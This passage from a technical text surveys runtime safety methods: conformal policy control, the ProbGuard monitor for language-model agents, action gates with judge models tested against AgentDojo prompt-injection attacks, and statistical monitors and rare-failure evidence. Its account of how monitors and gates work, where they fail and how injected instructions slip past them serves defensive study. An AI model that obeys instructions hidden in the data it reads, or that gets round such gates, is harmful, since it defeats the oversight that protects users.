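In a second test, a quadcopter flew among five others. The margin shrank from 8 m to about 1 m within five updates, and the reward rose from about 1.6 to 2.7. No method had a collision, even those without an allowance, because the other quadcopters had learned to avoid collisions and hardly reacted to the policy changes. The test is therefore evidence of better performance but not of better safety. The margin was also the largest of five, each covering one quadcopter with 90% probability, so the union bound guarantees only 50% coverage for all five together. The test also used a κ of 0.6, which is too large for the convergence theorem to apply.

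### Limiting the departure from a safe policy

The small-step method needs a limit on how other agents react. Another approach uses something the designer can often compute exactly, which is how much more often the new policy chooses each action than the old one did. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, start from a policy whose risk is known to be acceptable and a new policy trained for performance. They combine the two by capping the new policy's probabilities:

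combined probability of action a ∝ min(new probability of a, β · safe probability of a)

The symbol ∝ means the program rescales the results to add up to 1. β now sets how far the agent may depart from the safe policy. A very small β gives back the safe policy, and a very large one leaves the new policy unchanged.

Suppose a cautious policy takes a ramp in 10% of passes and a corridor in the other 90%, while a faster new policy takes the ramp in 80%. With β = 2, the cap for the ramp is 2 × 10% = 20%. The corridor keeps its 20% under the new policy because its cap is 180%. After rescaling, the robot takes each route half the time. It can do this without computing the rescaled probabilities by drawing a route from the new policy, always accepting the corridor, accepting the ramp one time in four, and drawing again after a rejection. This takes 2.5 draws per pass on average, and with language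 models every draw takes computing time.

To choose β, the program reweights the data from the safe policy, much as weighted conformal prediction does for covariate shift. Suppose the log contains 100 ramp passes with 8 drops and 900 corridor passes with 9 drops. With β = 2, the robot would take the ramp five times as often as before, so each ramp pass gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5. Each corridor pass gets 0.5/0.9 = 5/9. The program also adds one imaginary pass that ends in a drop and has the largest weight. The estimated risk is then

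(8 · 5 + 9 · 5/9 + 5) / (100 · 5 + 900 · 5/9 + 5) = 50/1,005 ≈ 4.98%

With a limit of 5%, β = 2 is just acceptable, but β = 2.1 exceeds the limit at 5.07%. The program starts with the smallest β and increases it until the estimate exceeds the limit. It searches in this order because picking the least cautious policy that appears safe from many candidates tends to select one whose estimated risk is too low.

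For losses between 0 and 1, the theorem bounds the expected loss by

α + max(α, 1 − α) · ε

where ε measures how much the chosen β depends on single cases. It is the average relative change in β when another case replaces one of the calibration cases. If α is 5% and ε is 1%, the bound is 5.95%. The proof requires that the safe policy really meets the limit and that both policies give some probability to the same actions. It also assumes exact weights. After several rounds of updates, these depend on every possible ordering of the past data, which takes too long to compute, so the experiments used approximations.

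The guarantee is an average over situations and calibration sets, and Prinster and colleagues point out that it is less informative about whether a particular action is safe. It also assumes that the situations the agent meets keep the same distribution and that each action has the same consequences as before. The operator can use the log to estimate what happens when the robot takes the ramp more often, but not what happens when drivers adapt to that change. To account for their adaptation, the operator needs new data or a limit on how much drivers react.

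In one experiment, a program had to choose measurements for learning a prediction task while avoiding infeasible ones. With a limit of 20%, the method kept the infeasible share at the target on all three data sets, and the predictions were sometimes better than without a limit. In a second experiment, a small language model with 14 million parameters designed sequences for an artificial problem modelled on biomolecules. Without a limit, more than 80% of its sequences were soon infeasible. The method kept this share under control, and with limits above 60%, the best designs were slightly better than without one, probably because the program wasted fewer evaluations.

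A limit of 60% makes sense only because an infeasible sequence wastes only one evaluation. Prinster and colleagues also tested a related method for setting thresholds, which removes doubtful claims from a language model's answers to medical questions. The method kept the share of false claims at or below the target and retained at least as many true claims as the alternatives did, but it doesn't change a policy.

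### Predicting what a language-model agent will do

A language-model agent uses a language model to choose actions and carries them out through tools, such as an email program or a robot's controls. The agent can respond to an intervention by, for example, giving up, asking for permission or trying another route to the same goal.

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor for such agents. An expert first describes the situation with a few yes-or-no statements, such as "the stove is on", "the agent is in the kitchen" and "the agent has been away for ten minutes". Each valid combination of answers is a state. The program then counts how often each state follows another in a number of observed runs. In the kitchen example, the stove went on in 31 of the 184 transitions (16.8%) from the state in which the agent was in the kitchen with the stove off. The program can also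 add one imaginary observation to every transition the expert considers possible, so that a transition missing from the data doesn't get a probability of zero.

The result is a Markov chain, which is like an MDP without a choice of actions. It describes the agent's usual behaviour rather than everything the agent could do. During operation, the monitor finds the current state and looks up the probability that the agent will stay safe from there. If this probability is below a threshold, the monitor either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt. The warning names the safety rule, the current state and the risky transition, but the agent can ignore it.

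They tested the monitor on simulated household tasks from a benchmark called SafeAgentBench, with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as the agent:

| Intervention when the predicted probability of safety is | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No intervention | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Below 30%: stop | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Below 50%: stop | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Below 70%: stop | 5.2% | 20.3% |
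| Below 90%: stop | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Below 90%: warn | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping the agent at the strictest threshold prevented most unsafe runs but reduced the number of completed tasks by more than four-fifths. Warnings led to fewer unsafe runs and more completed tasks than stopping the agent at a 50% threshold.

The predicted probability means different things in the two modes. Until the monitor stops an agent, the agent behaves exactly as it would without a monitor. If the threshold is 90% and the monitor lets the agent start, the chain predicts at most a 10% chance of a violation in an unmonitored run. If standing still is safe, stopping the agent can only reduce this chance. Standing still may not be safe if, for example, the agent has just left a pan on the stove. If the chain is correct and stopping is safe, the share of unsafe runs therefore can't exceed 10%, and the measured share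 was 2.6%.

A warning changes what the agent does next, but the chain's data all come from runs before deployment, when agents received no warnings. The 10% limit is therefore no longer justified, and the measured share was 14.1%. To get a meaningful prediction, the designer could record runs with warnings switched on and model the warning as an action in an MDP. The new estimates would be valid only for the monitor used in those runs.

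The limit isn't certain in stop mode either, because the chains came from only 30 runs per task. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues calculate that limiting the error to ten percentage points with 95% confidence would take between 530 and about 100,000 runs for the household tasks. They say they were testing whether the monitor is useful with little data. Even with that many runs, the guarantee would cover only estimation errors. If the agent's next step depends on something the yes-or-no statements leave out, the chain can be wrong no matter how many runs it is based on.

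The monitor was also tested on Apollo, a self-driving system that doesn't use a language model, in seven simulated scenarios that ended in a collision or a traffic violation. With a threshold of 30%, it raised an alarm before every violation and gave no false alarms on a separate set of safe runs. The longest warning was 15.8 seconds, but three scenarios had less than a second of warning. One of these had only 0.01 seconds, which is shorter than the roughly 0.1 seconds the monitor needs for its calculation. With a threshold of 70%, the longest warning was 38.7 seconds, but the monitor also raised an alarm in every safe run, so the longer warning is little evidence that it can predict danger.

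### What a gate can enforce

Many systems for language-model agents use a gate, which checks each proposed action and either allows or blocks it. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) separates rules that a program can check exactly from rules that need a judge, meaning a model that scores how likely an action is to violate a rule. A program can exactly check "Never transfer more than $1,000 a day to one recipient", but "Never email personal data to a stranger" needs a judge to decide what counts as personal data.

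Ray proves exactly which rules a gate can enforce if it must decide before each irreversible action and may never interfere with an agent that follows the rules. They are the rules whose violations show up after finitely many actions and that the gate can recognise with its memory. The gate cannot enforce "Every payment must eventually receive a confirmation", because it has to allow or block the payment before it is clear whether a confirmation will follow. For the rules it can enforce, the gate works for every possible sequence of proposed actions, so it remains reliable even if the agent changes its behaviour in response to the gate.

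A designer may also want to check whether a set of rules can ever block anything. Ray proves that no algorithm can decide this in general if the rules use two counters that go up and down and can be tested for zero. An algorithm does exist for a simpler class of rules, which includes spending limits and bans on sending anything after the user revokes access.

### Why a judge's accuracy is not enough

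A gate that relies on a judge sometimes misses violations and sometimes blocks harmless actions. If the stream of proposals is fixed, the Neyman–Pearson lemma gives the best possible trade-off between these two errors for any given information. But blocking an action can change what the agent proposes next. Ray uses two small systems to show that, when this happens, recordings of the agent without a gate and the judge's accuracy aren't enough to determine how well a gate will work.

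In both systems, the agent makes two proposals. The first is a violation with probability 10%, and the judge gives every proposal the same score. If the gate allows the first proposal, the second is always harmless. If the gate blocks it, the agent in system A makes a harmless second proposal, while the agent in system B tries again and its second proposal is a violation with probability 20%. (Ray's proof works for any probabilities between 0 and 1.)

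To rule out every violation, the gate has to block the first proposal in both systems, because the judge can't distinguish harmful first proposals from harmless ones. In system A, this blocks an average of 0.9 harmless proposals per run. In system B, the gate must also block the second proposal, which raises the average to 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7. Without a gate, the systems behave identically, and the judge is equally accurate in both. Data from ungated runs can't reveal which system the designer has, however much is collected, because it doesn't include the agent's reaction to a block.

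A designer who knows how the agent reacts to a block can compute the best gate. Ray does this for a model in which 40% of first proposals get a high risk score. Of these, 80% are violations, compared with 20% of the proposals with a low score. If each block ended the run, a gate that blocks only high scores would have a risk of 0.6 × 20% = 12%. But the agent tries again after a block, and its new proposal gets a low score but has a 60% chance of being a violation. The gate lets this proposal through, so the total risk is 12% + 0.4 × 60% = 36%.

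A gate that stores the first score can do better than a fixed threshold, because it can treat a low score after a blocked high one as suspicious. With a risk limit of 5%, the best such gate blocks 0.55 harmless proposals per run, compared with 1.14 for the best fixed threshold.

### Calibrating and running a gate

Ray also tested 23 judges on 97 harmless user requests and 35 attack goals from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the data that an agent reads. Each gate blocks everything that scores at or above its threshold. Ray set the thresholds by conformal calibration on known violations, much as Feldman and colleagues set their flight alarm, aiming to miss at most 5% of violations.

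At the 5% target, every judge's gate blocked everything. That target needs at least 19 violations in each calibration set, but Ray split the 35 violations into two halves, so each set contained only 17 or 18. Even a perfect judge would have had to block everything, so this result isn't evidence that the judges are poor. Ray gives the same explanation and calls such a certificate vacuous.

With a target of 10%, the threshold is the lowest score of any violation in the calibration half. At this threshold, the judge Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, missed only 1% of violations but blocked 78% of harmless requests. With so few violations, a single one that looks harmless can lower the threshold this far. Ray also proves that a threshold calibrated on ordinary violations is not guaranteed to keep its miss rate if an adversary can alter what the judge reads.

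These tests used a fixed list of instructions. To include the agent's reactions, Ray ran a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, as the agent through 949 complete AgentDojo episodes with each gate. One gate used a judge with 3 billion parameters and the other a judge with 7 billion, each with a threshold chosen by hand:

| Gate | Successful attacks | Blocked tool calls | Completed tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
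| None | 45 | 0% | 25.4% |
| 7B judge | 30 | 12% | 24.3% |
| 3B judge | 4 | 78% | 18.0% |

The gate with the smaller (3B) judge stopped most attacks, but mainly by blocking most of what the agent tried to do. The larger judge's gate blocked far less, and its effect on attacks could be due to chance. In 560 of the episodes, the agent worked in a simulated office, where no attack succeeded even without a gate. The 3B judge's gate still blocked 85% of calls in these episodes, and the share of completed tasks fell from 26.4% to 16.3%. This drop accounts for about 57 of the 70 tasks lost overall. An operator who knew where attacks can succeed could have used the gate only there and avoided most of the loss.

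A good score on the fixed list did not guarantee a useful gate. Ray ran the agent on two groups of tasks with Gemma-2-9B as the judge, using three high thresholds. On the banking tasks, the strictest gate blocked 35% of calls. Successful attacks fell only from 12 to 9 out of 144, while completed tasks fell from 41% to 33%.

To examine the agent's reactions more closely, Ray repeated the 389 episodes from task groups where attacks can succeed and compared each one with and without a gate. With the 3B judge, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate, and 5 succeeded only with it. With the 7B judge, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate as proof that blocking one action can lead the agent to actions that let another attack succeed.

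The theory makes this plausible, but the experiment doesn't distinguish it from chance. The agent's behaviour varied between runs even with the same settings, and the number of successful attacks without a gate fell from 45 in the original test to 38 in the repetition. Even without a gate, then, some attacks would succeed in one run and fail in the next. Comparing two sets of ungated runs in the same way would show how many of the 5 and the 22 this variation explains.

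## Testing during operation whether the assumptions still hold

An operator may not notice for weeks that the roof leaks or that the drivers have grown bolder, and the shield's stated bound does not change in the meantime. But a running system produces new data at every step, which a monitor can use either to estimate the current danger, assuming the model is correct, or to test the model itself.

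### Inferring the current risk from noisy observations

A hidden Markov model describes a system that changes state at random while the monitor sees only an observation that depends on the state. *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (van der Maas and Junges, 2025) gives the example of a car that can be on a dry road, on ice or off the road. These are the probabilities of its next state:

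| Current state | Dry road next | Ice next | Off the road next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dry road | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| Ice | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Off the road | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The sensor reports "dry" on a dry road and "icy" in both other states. The monitor keeps a probability for each state, like the belief in Scarbro and Mangal's shield. Suppose the first reading is "dry" and the second is "icy". The car is then on ice with probability 90% and off the road with probability 10%. When another reading arrives, the monitor updates these numbers:

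1. It applies the table. The car is now on a dry road with probability 45%, on ice with probability 22.5% and off the road with probability 32.5%.
2. It removes every state that the reading rules out. Another "icy" rules out the dry road.
3. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, 55%. The probability that the car is off the road is now 32.5/55, or 59%.

With an alarm threshold of 25%, the monitor raises the alarm after the second "icy". In this model, the rule "raise an alarm after two icy readings in a row" gives the same alarms without calculating probabilities. Van der Maas and Junges find such rules automatically and prove them correct. A learning program proposes a rule, and a checking program searches for a sequence of readings on which the rule is wrong. The learning program uses that sequence to improve the rule, and the process repeats until the search finds no errors.

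The proof covers every sequence up to a fixed length, about 10²² sequences in one test. Monitors built using up to 100,000 random sequences instead of the exhaustive search missed alarms in 6 of 38 benchmarks. The exhaustive search can be slow. For a driving model with only three states, ruling out false alarms took at most a second for sequences of 10 readings but about 21 minutes for sequences of 25.

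A monitor that is correct in this sense raises no alarm after the first "icy", even though the car is already off the road one time in ten. The proof also assumes that the probabilities in the table are exact. If the car left a dry road 30% of the time instead of 10%, the risk after the first "icy" would already be 30%, but the proven rule would still raise no alarm until the second.

Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, learn the model from simulated runs and keep an interval for each transition probability. As with an interval MDP, their monitor uses the highest risk that the intervals allow. To save data, the program simulates more runs near sequences where the highest and lowest risks are still far apart. The intervals converge to the true probabilities as the number of runs grows without limit, but they have no stated confidence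 level for any finite number of runs.

In one test, the monitors estimated the risk of a collision between two robots. The monitor that treated the observed frequencies as exact underestimated the risk for almost half of the sequences, usually by a little, while the interval monitor hardly ever did. In a model built with some very rarely visited states, the frequency-based monitor rated some high-risk situations as low-risk.

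The interval monitor also underestimated the risk in a version of snakes and ladders where the learning program lacked some of the state variables, and widening the intervals can't make up for missing variables. On an airport model with 10,760 states, every method's estimates were far from the exact risk, and the experiment on a model twice as large didn't finish within 12 hours.

### Why an ordinary test can't run at every step

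These monitors rely on their model, so they can't detect that it has become wrong. To test the model, the operator has to compare its predictions with what happens. Suppose the shield assumes that the robot drops its load in at most 6% of ramp passes. After each pass, the operator could compute the probability of at least as many drops as observed if the true rate were 6% (the p-value), and raise an alarm whenever it is below 5%.

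A single test planned in advance gives a false alarm at most 5% of the time. Every further test gives chance another opportunity, as when a designer keeps recomputing a confidence interval. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* lists the effect for trials that compare two equally good treatments and test the accumulated data at regular intervals:

| Number of tests at the 5% level | Chance of at least one false alarm |
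| --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |
| Unlimited | 100% |

A robot that tests its model ten times a second runs 1,000 tests in under two minutes, and repeating an ordinary statistical test this way can cause false alarms. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) simulated 100 comparisons between two identical data streams, with a test after every new pair of data points. One ordinary test raised false alarms in 64 of the comparisons and another in 57, while a test designed for continuous checking raised none.

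### Evidence as a product of fair bets

*Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes the remedy, a running measure of evidence called an e-process. One way to build it is to imagine a gambler who bets against the assumption. The gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets on a drop before every pass, at odds that would be fair if the true drop rate were exactly 6%. Each pass multiplies the money by

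E = 1 + λ · (z − 0.06)

where z is 1 if the robot drops the load and 0 otherwise. The gambler chooses λ, the size of the bet, before seeing the result. With λ = 1, a drop multiplies the money by 1.94 and a safe pass multiplies it by 0.94. At a drop rate of 6%, the average factor is 0.06 × 1.94 + 0.94 × 0.94 = 1, so the gambler gains nothing on average. At a lower rate, the gambler loses on average. The evidence after t passes is the product of all the factors so far:

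Mₜ = E₁ · E₂ · … · Eₜ

If the assumption is true, a large Mₜ requires a lucky streak, and Ville's inequality limits how likely that is:

P(Mₜ ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

To see why, suppose the gambler stops as soon as the money reaches 1/α. No stopping rule can make fair or unfavourable bets profitable on average, so the average final amount is at most 1. If the gambler reached 1/α with probability greater than α, that average would exceed α · 1/α = 1, which is impossible.

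For a false-alarm rate of 5%, the alarm threshold is therefore 1/0.05 = 20. The operator can check after every pass, for as long as the robot runs, and the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays at or below 5%. If each step multiplies the evidence by 1.1, the alarm comes after 32 steps, because 1.1³¹ is about 19.2 and 1.1³² is about 21.1. The ratio L in Wald's test is also a product of such bets, which are fair if the risk is 4%.

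The size of the bets affects how soon the alarm comes, and whether it comes at all, but not the false-alarm guarantee. Suppose the leak has raised the drop rate to 8%. With λ = 1, the average factor is 1.02, but that average depends on rare streaks of drops. In a typical series of 100 passes, eight drops and 92 safe passes multiply the money by 1.94⁸ × 0.94⁹², or about 0.68, so the money usually shrinks even though the assumption is false. The best bet against a rate of 8% is about λ = 0.35, and even then the alarm takes more than 900 passes on average, by which time the robot has dropped more than 70 loads. With the best bet against a rate of 30%, the monitor would detect a rise to that rate in only about a dozen passes.

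### Monitoring the losses

An operator rarely knows the new drop rate, so the program has to choose its bets from past results. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, do this for any loss between 0 and 1. The hypothesis is that the expected loss at every step, given everything that happened before, is at most a limit ε. They assume nothing about the kind of shift, which can be sudden, gradual or repeated. The bet is approximately the one that makes the evidence grow fastest:

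λ = (m − ε) / (v + (m − ε)²)

Here m and v are the mean and variance of recent losses. The program bets nothing while m is below ε, and it never bets more than 1/(2ε). It may base its bets on recent data alone, but the product must include every bet, because a program that could drop old losing bets would eventually show a profit even if the assumptions held.

In one application, the method monitored several settings of a classifier at once, each with its own e-process, and rejected a setting when the evidence against it reached the threshold. The guarantee holds for each setting separately, so it doesn't cover an operator who keeps switching to a setting that hasn't yet been rejected.

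The tests included satellite images of land whose use changed over five years and sensor data from a ship's gas turbine whose compressor wore out. Both the limit ε and the false-alarm rate were 10%. Among the methods with a false-alarm guarantee, the adaptive product had the shortest delays. Comparing the running average of the losses with ε tended to be faster, but it rejected some settings before they exceeded the limit.

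Timans and colleagues prove that the monitor will eventually raise an alarm if the risk stays above the limit from some point on. They don't guarantee how soon, and give only a rough estimate of the delay. The delay is longer if the violation is small or follows a long period with the risk below the limit. Like adaptive conformal inference, the method also needs the true outcome after every step. If the loss is a collision, collisions have to happen before the monitor can raise an alarm.

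### Testing a barrier certificate

A barrier certificate can provide evidence before anything has gone wrong. It is a function B of the state with three properties:

1. B is never negative.
2. B is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
3. From any safe state, the average value of B after the next step is no higher than its current value.

The third property makes B behave like the gambler's money. The system can enter an unsafe state only if B rises from its starting value to at least 1. By Ville's inequality, the probability that this ever happens is at most the starting value. A run that starts at B = 0.05 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever entering an unsafe state.

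*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu et al., 2026) gives a simple example in which the state is a number x and the safe states lie between −1 and 1. At each step, x becomes r · x · (1 − x²), where r is random and r² averages 1. The function B = x² is a valid certificate because its average next value is x² · (1 − x²)², which is at most x². For a start at 0.4, it bounds the risk of leaving the safe states by 16%. The true risk is zero, because r is never larger than 2 and so x can't exceed 0.77 after the first step.

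For complicated systems, the certificate is often a neural network. A designer can build the first two properties into the network, but the network learns the third from samples. It may fail in states that the samples missed, or after the environment changes. Cao and colleagues test the hypothesis that the third property holds throughout the current run. Each step multiplies the evidence by

E = 1 + λ · (B after the step − B before the step)

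so a sustained rise in B counts against the certificate. The program sets λ to the sum of the recent changes in B divided by the sum of their squares, and the weight of each change shrinks by 8% per step. Without this forgetting, the sum would be the total change since the start, and an early fall in B could hide a later rise. The program doesn't bet while the sum is negative. It also keeps λ at or below 1/B, because B can fall to zero in one step and the evidence must never become negative.

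A simpler monitor raises the alarm when B reaches 20 times its starting value. It has the same false-alarm guarantee and amounts to always betting λ = 1/B, so it loses evidence whenever B falls. Cao and colleagues compared the two on three simulated systems, one of them with and without a disturbance. They used 1,000 starting states, 1,000 runs from each, 400 steps per run and a false-alarm limit of 5%. The last two columns give the share of starting states from which more than 5% of runs raised an alarm:

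| System | Valid certificate? | Adaptive bets | Ratio of B to its start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The one-dimensional example | Yes | 0% | 0% |
| Oscillator | Yes | 0% | 0% |
| The same oscillator, disturbed from step 100 | No | 82.1% | 18.1% |
| Second oscillator, with a neural controller | No | 79.0% | 24.0% |

The adaptive bets detected the invalid certificates from far more starting states than the simpler monitor did. The simpler monitor was better in a few cases, mainly where B started very low, because B then had only a short way to rise.

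### Patient and impatient thresholds

The threshold of 20 can also vary during a run. For a run of K steps, Cao and colleagues raise the alarm at step t if

Mₜ ≥ a^(K − t) / α

With a = 1, the threshold is constant. With a above 1 (the patient monitor), the threshold starts high and falls. In the paper's main setting, it drops from about 1,090 to 20 by the last step, so a brief fluctuation at the start is unlikely to trigger an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is still at most 5%. With a below 1 (the impatient monitor), the threshold starts low and rises. In the paper's version, it goes from about 7.4 to 20, which gives earlier alarms but weakens the false-alarm limit to 13.6%. This weakening is provably unavoidable, because a threshold fixed in advance can't guarantee a 5% limit for every possible evidence process if it is below 20 at any step.

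With the patient threshold, stopping each run at its alarm reduced the share of unsafe runs in the second oscillator from 42.9% to 22.7%. In the disturbed oscillator, the certificate had become invalid and about 47% of runs raised an alarm, but none became unsafe even without a stop.

### A robot arm with faults

Cao and colleagues also tested the monitor on a simulated robot arm. The policy was π0.5, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The arm had to open a drawer, put a bowl on a plate or put a wine bottle on a rack. A run counted as unsafe if the arm moved outside a box-shaped region around the workspace. The tests included six faults, such as rotating the arm's commands by 180° or applying a constant sideways force. An alarm set the motion command to zero and locked the joints.

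Without the stop, 83 of the 180 faulty runs became unsafe. With the stop and an impatient threshold, 19 did. The nominal false-alarm rate was 10%, but the impatient threshold raises the guaranteed limit to about 27%. The choice of threshold mattered a great deal:

| Threshold | Limit on false alarms | Faulty runs with an alarm | Unsafe runs with the stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Impatient | 27% | 137 | 19 |
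| Constant | 10% | 131 | 40 |
| Patient | 10% | 63 | 65 |

None of the 30 fault-free runs raised an alarm at any of the three thresholds, which is encouraging but consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 10%. The theoretical limits apply only if the certificate is valid when there is no fault, and nobody has proved that for these networks. Each network was trained on 20 fault-free runs and 120 artificial unsafe states, with 134 numbers describing each state. If the certificate is invalid from the start, the monitor may stop healthy runs more often than the theoretical limit, and those alarms would count as correct under the test.

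Evaluating the certificate and updating the evidence took 0.43 milliseconds per step on average, less than 1% of the 50 milliseconds between commands. The larger drawback is that a locked arm doesn't finish its task, although few faulty runs succeeded with or without the stop (10 with it and 12 without). Cao and colleagues then used data from a few more monitored runs to correct the commands for each fault. With the corrected policy, the arm completed 101 of the 180 runs, and only one became unsafe.

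### Missed and late alarms

Ville's inequality limits the probability of a false alarm, but not how often the monitor fails to detect that the tested hypothesis has become false, or how long detection takes. For example, a monitor that is switched off meets a 5% limit on false alarms but detects nothing. An operator therefore can't treat the absence of an alarm as proof that the certificate holds or that the system is safe.

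Cao and colleagues state that a run can move towards the unsafe region without triggering an alarm as long as the changes in B remain consistent with the certificate. They don't count this as a failure of the monitor, because it is meant to test the certificate, not to predict accidents. Even a valid certificate with a starting value of 0.16 allows up to 16% of runs to end in an unsafe state. In the robot test, some faults drove the arm out of the box within 35 to 39 steps, less than two seconds, before enough evidence had accumulated for an alarm.

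Stricter control of false alarms makes such delays longer. The monitor resets its evidence at the start of each run, so a 5% limit per run still allows an average of five false alarms in 100 runs. To keep the chance of any false alarm in 100 runs to at most 5%, the operator can use the union bound and limit each run to 0.05%, which raises the threshold from 20 to 2,000. If the evidence grows by a factor of 1.1 per step, the alarm then comes after 80 steps instead of 32, or 4 seconds instead of 1.6 for the robot arm.

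## How much evidence a very small failure probability needs

A warehouse operator can tolerate a robot dropping its load in a few percent of passes. If the robot could also crush a person, the operator would want the risk of that to be perhaps one in a million or less per pass. Usually the only evidence is that no such accident has happened yet, and the strength of that evidence depends on how many passes the record covers.

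### The rule of three

Suppose the robot has completed n independent passes without an accident. If the true risk per pass is p, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper limit is

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 200 passes without an accident, the limit is 1.5%. The Clopper–Pearson limit given earlier for the same record was 1.8% because half of that interval's 5% error is assigned to a lower limit. For 99% confidence, the limit is 4.6/n. A single accident in the record raises the 95% limit to about 4.7/n.

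Read the other way, the rule says that establishing a risk of p takes about 3/p trials without a failure. The last two columns give the smallest calibration sets with which conformal prediction can reach the same risk, from the formula derived earlier:

| Risk | Trials without a failure | Time at one trial per second | Conformal cases, average guarantee | Conformal cases, 95% confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
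| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 50 minutes | 999 | 2,995 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 35 days | 999,999 | 3 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 95 years | 999,999,999 | 3 billion |

The second and last columns agree because they come from the same calculation. A margin equal to the largest calibration error is too small only if none of the n errors came from the worst fraction p of all possible errors, which has probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Conformal prediction therefore needs just as many cases, although none of them has to be an accident. With the smallest permitted calibration set, the margin also depends entirely on the largest error.

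### Fleets and shared flaws

A fleet of 1,000 robots that each make 100 passes a day makes 36.5 million passes a year. If the risk of an accident is one in a million per pass, the operator should expect 36 or 37 accidents a year. To keep the chance of any accident in a year to 1%, the operator can allow each pass a risk of about one in 3.65 billion. Showing that the risk is this low takes 11 billion passes without an accident, or 300 years of operation for this fleet.

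Showing that a fleet's risk of failure over a given period is at most 1% takes about 300 such periods without a failure, whether the fleet has ten robots or ten thousand. A larger fleet collects data faster, but it also makes more passes in each period, and something can go wrong on any of them.

All this assumes that the passes are independent, but copies of one program often don't behave independently. Suppose each of the 1,000 robots has a 0.1% chance of an accident in a given year, so the fleet averages one accident a year. If the accidents are independent, about 63% of years have at least one, and a year with more than five is very unlikely. If instead the whole risk comes from one software flaw, which some unusual event triggers in every robot at once, the average is still one accident a year, but 999 years in 1,000 have none, and in the remaining year all 1,000 robots have an accident.

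The second fleet would probably have no failures in ten years. Each year is only one independent trial, so this record gives an upper limit of about 26% per year on the failure probability. An operator who counted 10,000 independent robot-years instead would compute a limit of 0.03%, well below the true 0.1%.

Engineers call this a common-cause failure. A milder case occurred in November 2026, when the robotaxi company Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, as Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Some had entered closed freeway lanes or failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. In June, Waymo had recalled more than 3,800 vehicles because they might enter closed freeway construction zones, according to Dent (2026) in *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*. Any vehicle with the same software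 could make the same mistake, but the vehicles didn't all fail at once because each had to meet a closed lane first. A storm that closed lanes across a city could therefore expose many of them to the same fault in one night.

### One failure in a billion flight hours

Civil aviation has the best-known target for a very rare failure, less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that the figure formally excluded software faults, but they argue that software shouldn't be exempt where engineers otherwise treat risk quantitatively. They also defend the number itself, pointing out that in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, a system that just meets it has about a 10% chance of causing at least one such failure, and that each aircraft has many critical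 systems.

By the rule of three, establishing this rate takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft flying continuously. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated the expected time to the first failure for a system with a failure probability of one in a billion per ten-hour flight. It is 1.14 million years when testing one copy and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once. They add that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies of such systems.

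Extrapolating from debugging data can still require impractically long tests. In this method, testers fix each fault they find and fit a curve to the falling failure rate. Butler and Finelli applied it to published data on a program whose failure probability per input had dropped from 98% to 0.08% as testers removed bugs. A flight-control program that runs ten times a second would need a failure probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. On the fitted curve, the program would reach that level after testers removed 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd alone would take an average of 340,000 years. This estimate also assumes that the curve keeps its shape over 11 orders of magnitude for which there are no data.

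Littlewood and Strigini explain that debugging slows down because faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first. The remaining faults are harder to find, and removing them improves reliability less. After 40 failures in one command-and-control system, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to failure. After 130 failures, the ratio was 71. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of execution.

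Each repair also creates a slightly different program and may introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini see no way to be highly confident in a repair except by running the repaired program for a long time. For example, Waymo's vehicles had been passing stopped school buses, and the company released a software update in late 2025. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026), most of the violations that US regulators are now investigating happened after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy.

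### The miles that driverless cars need

Cars are an easier case than aircraft, because human drivers set a much lower standard. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles driven in the United States. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel for a comparison with these rates at 95% confidence:

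| What the test should show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rate no higher than the human one, if the test has no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| The actual rate to within 20%, if it equals the human one | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles | 51 million miles |
| Rate below the human one, if it is 20% lower | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

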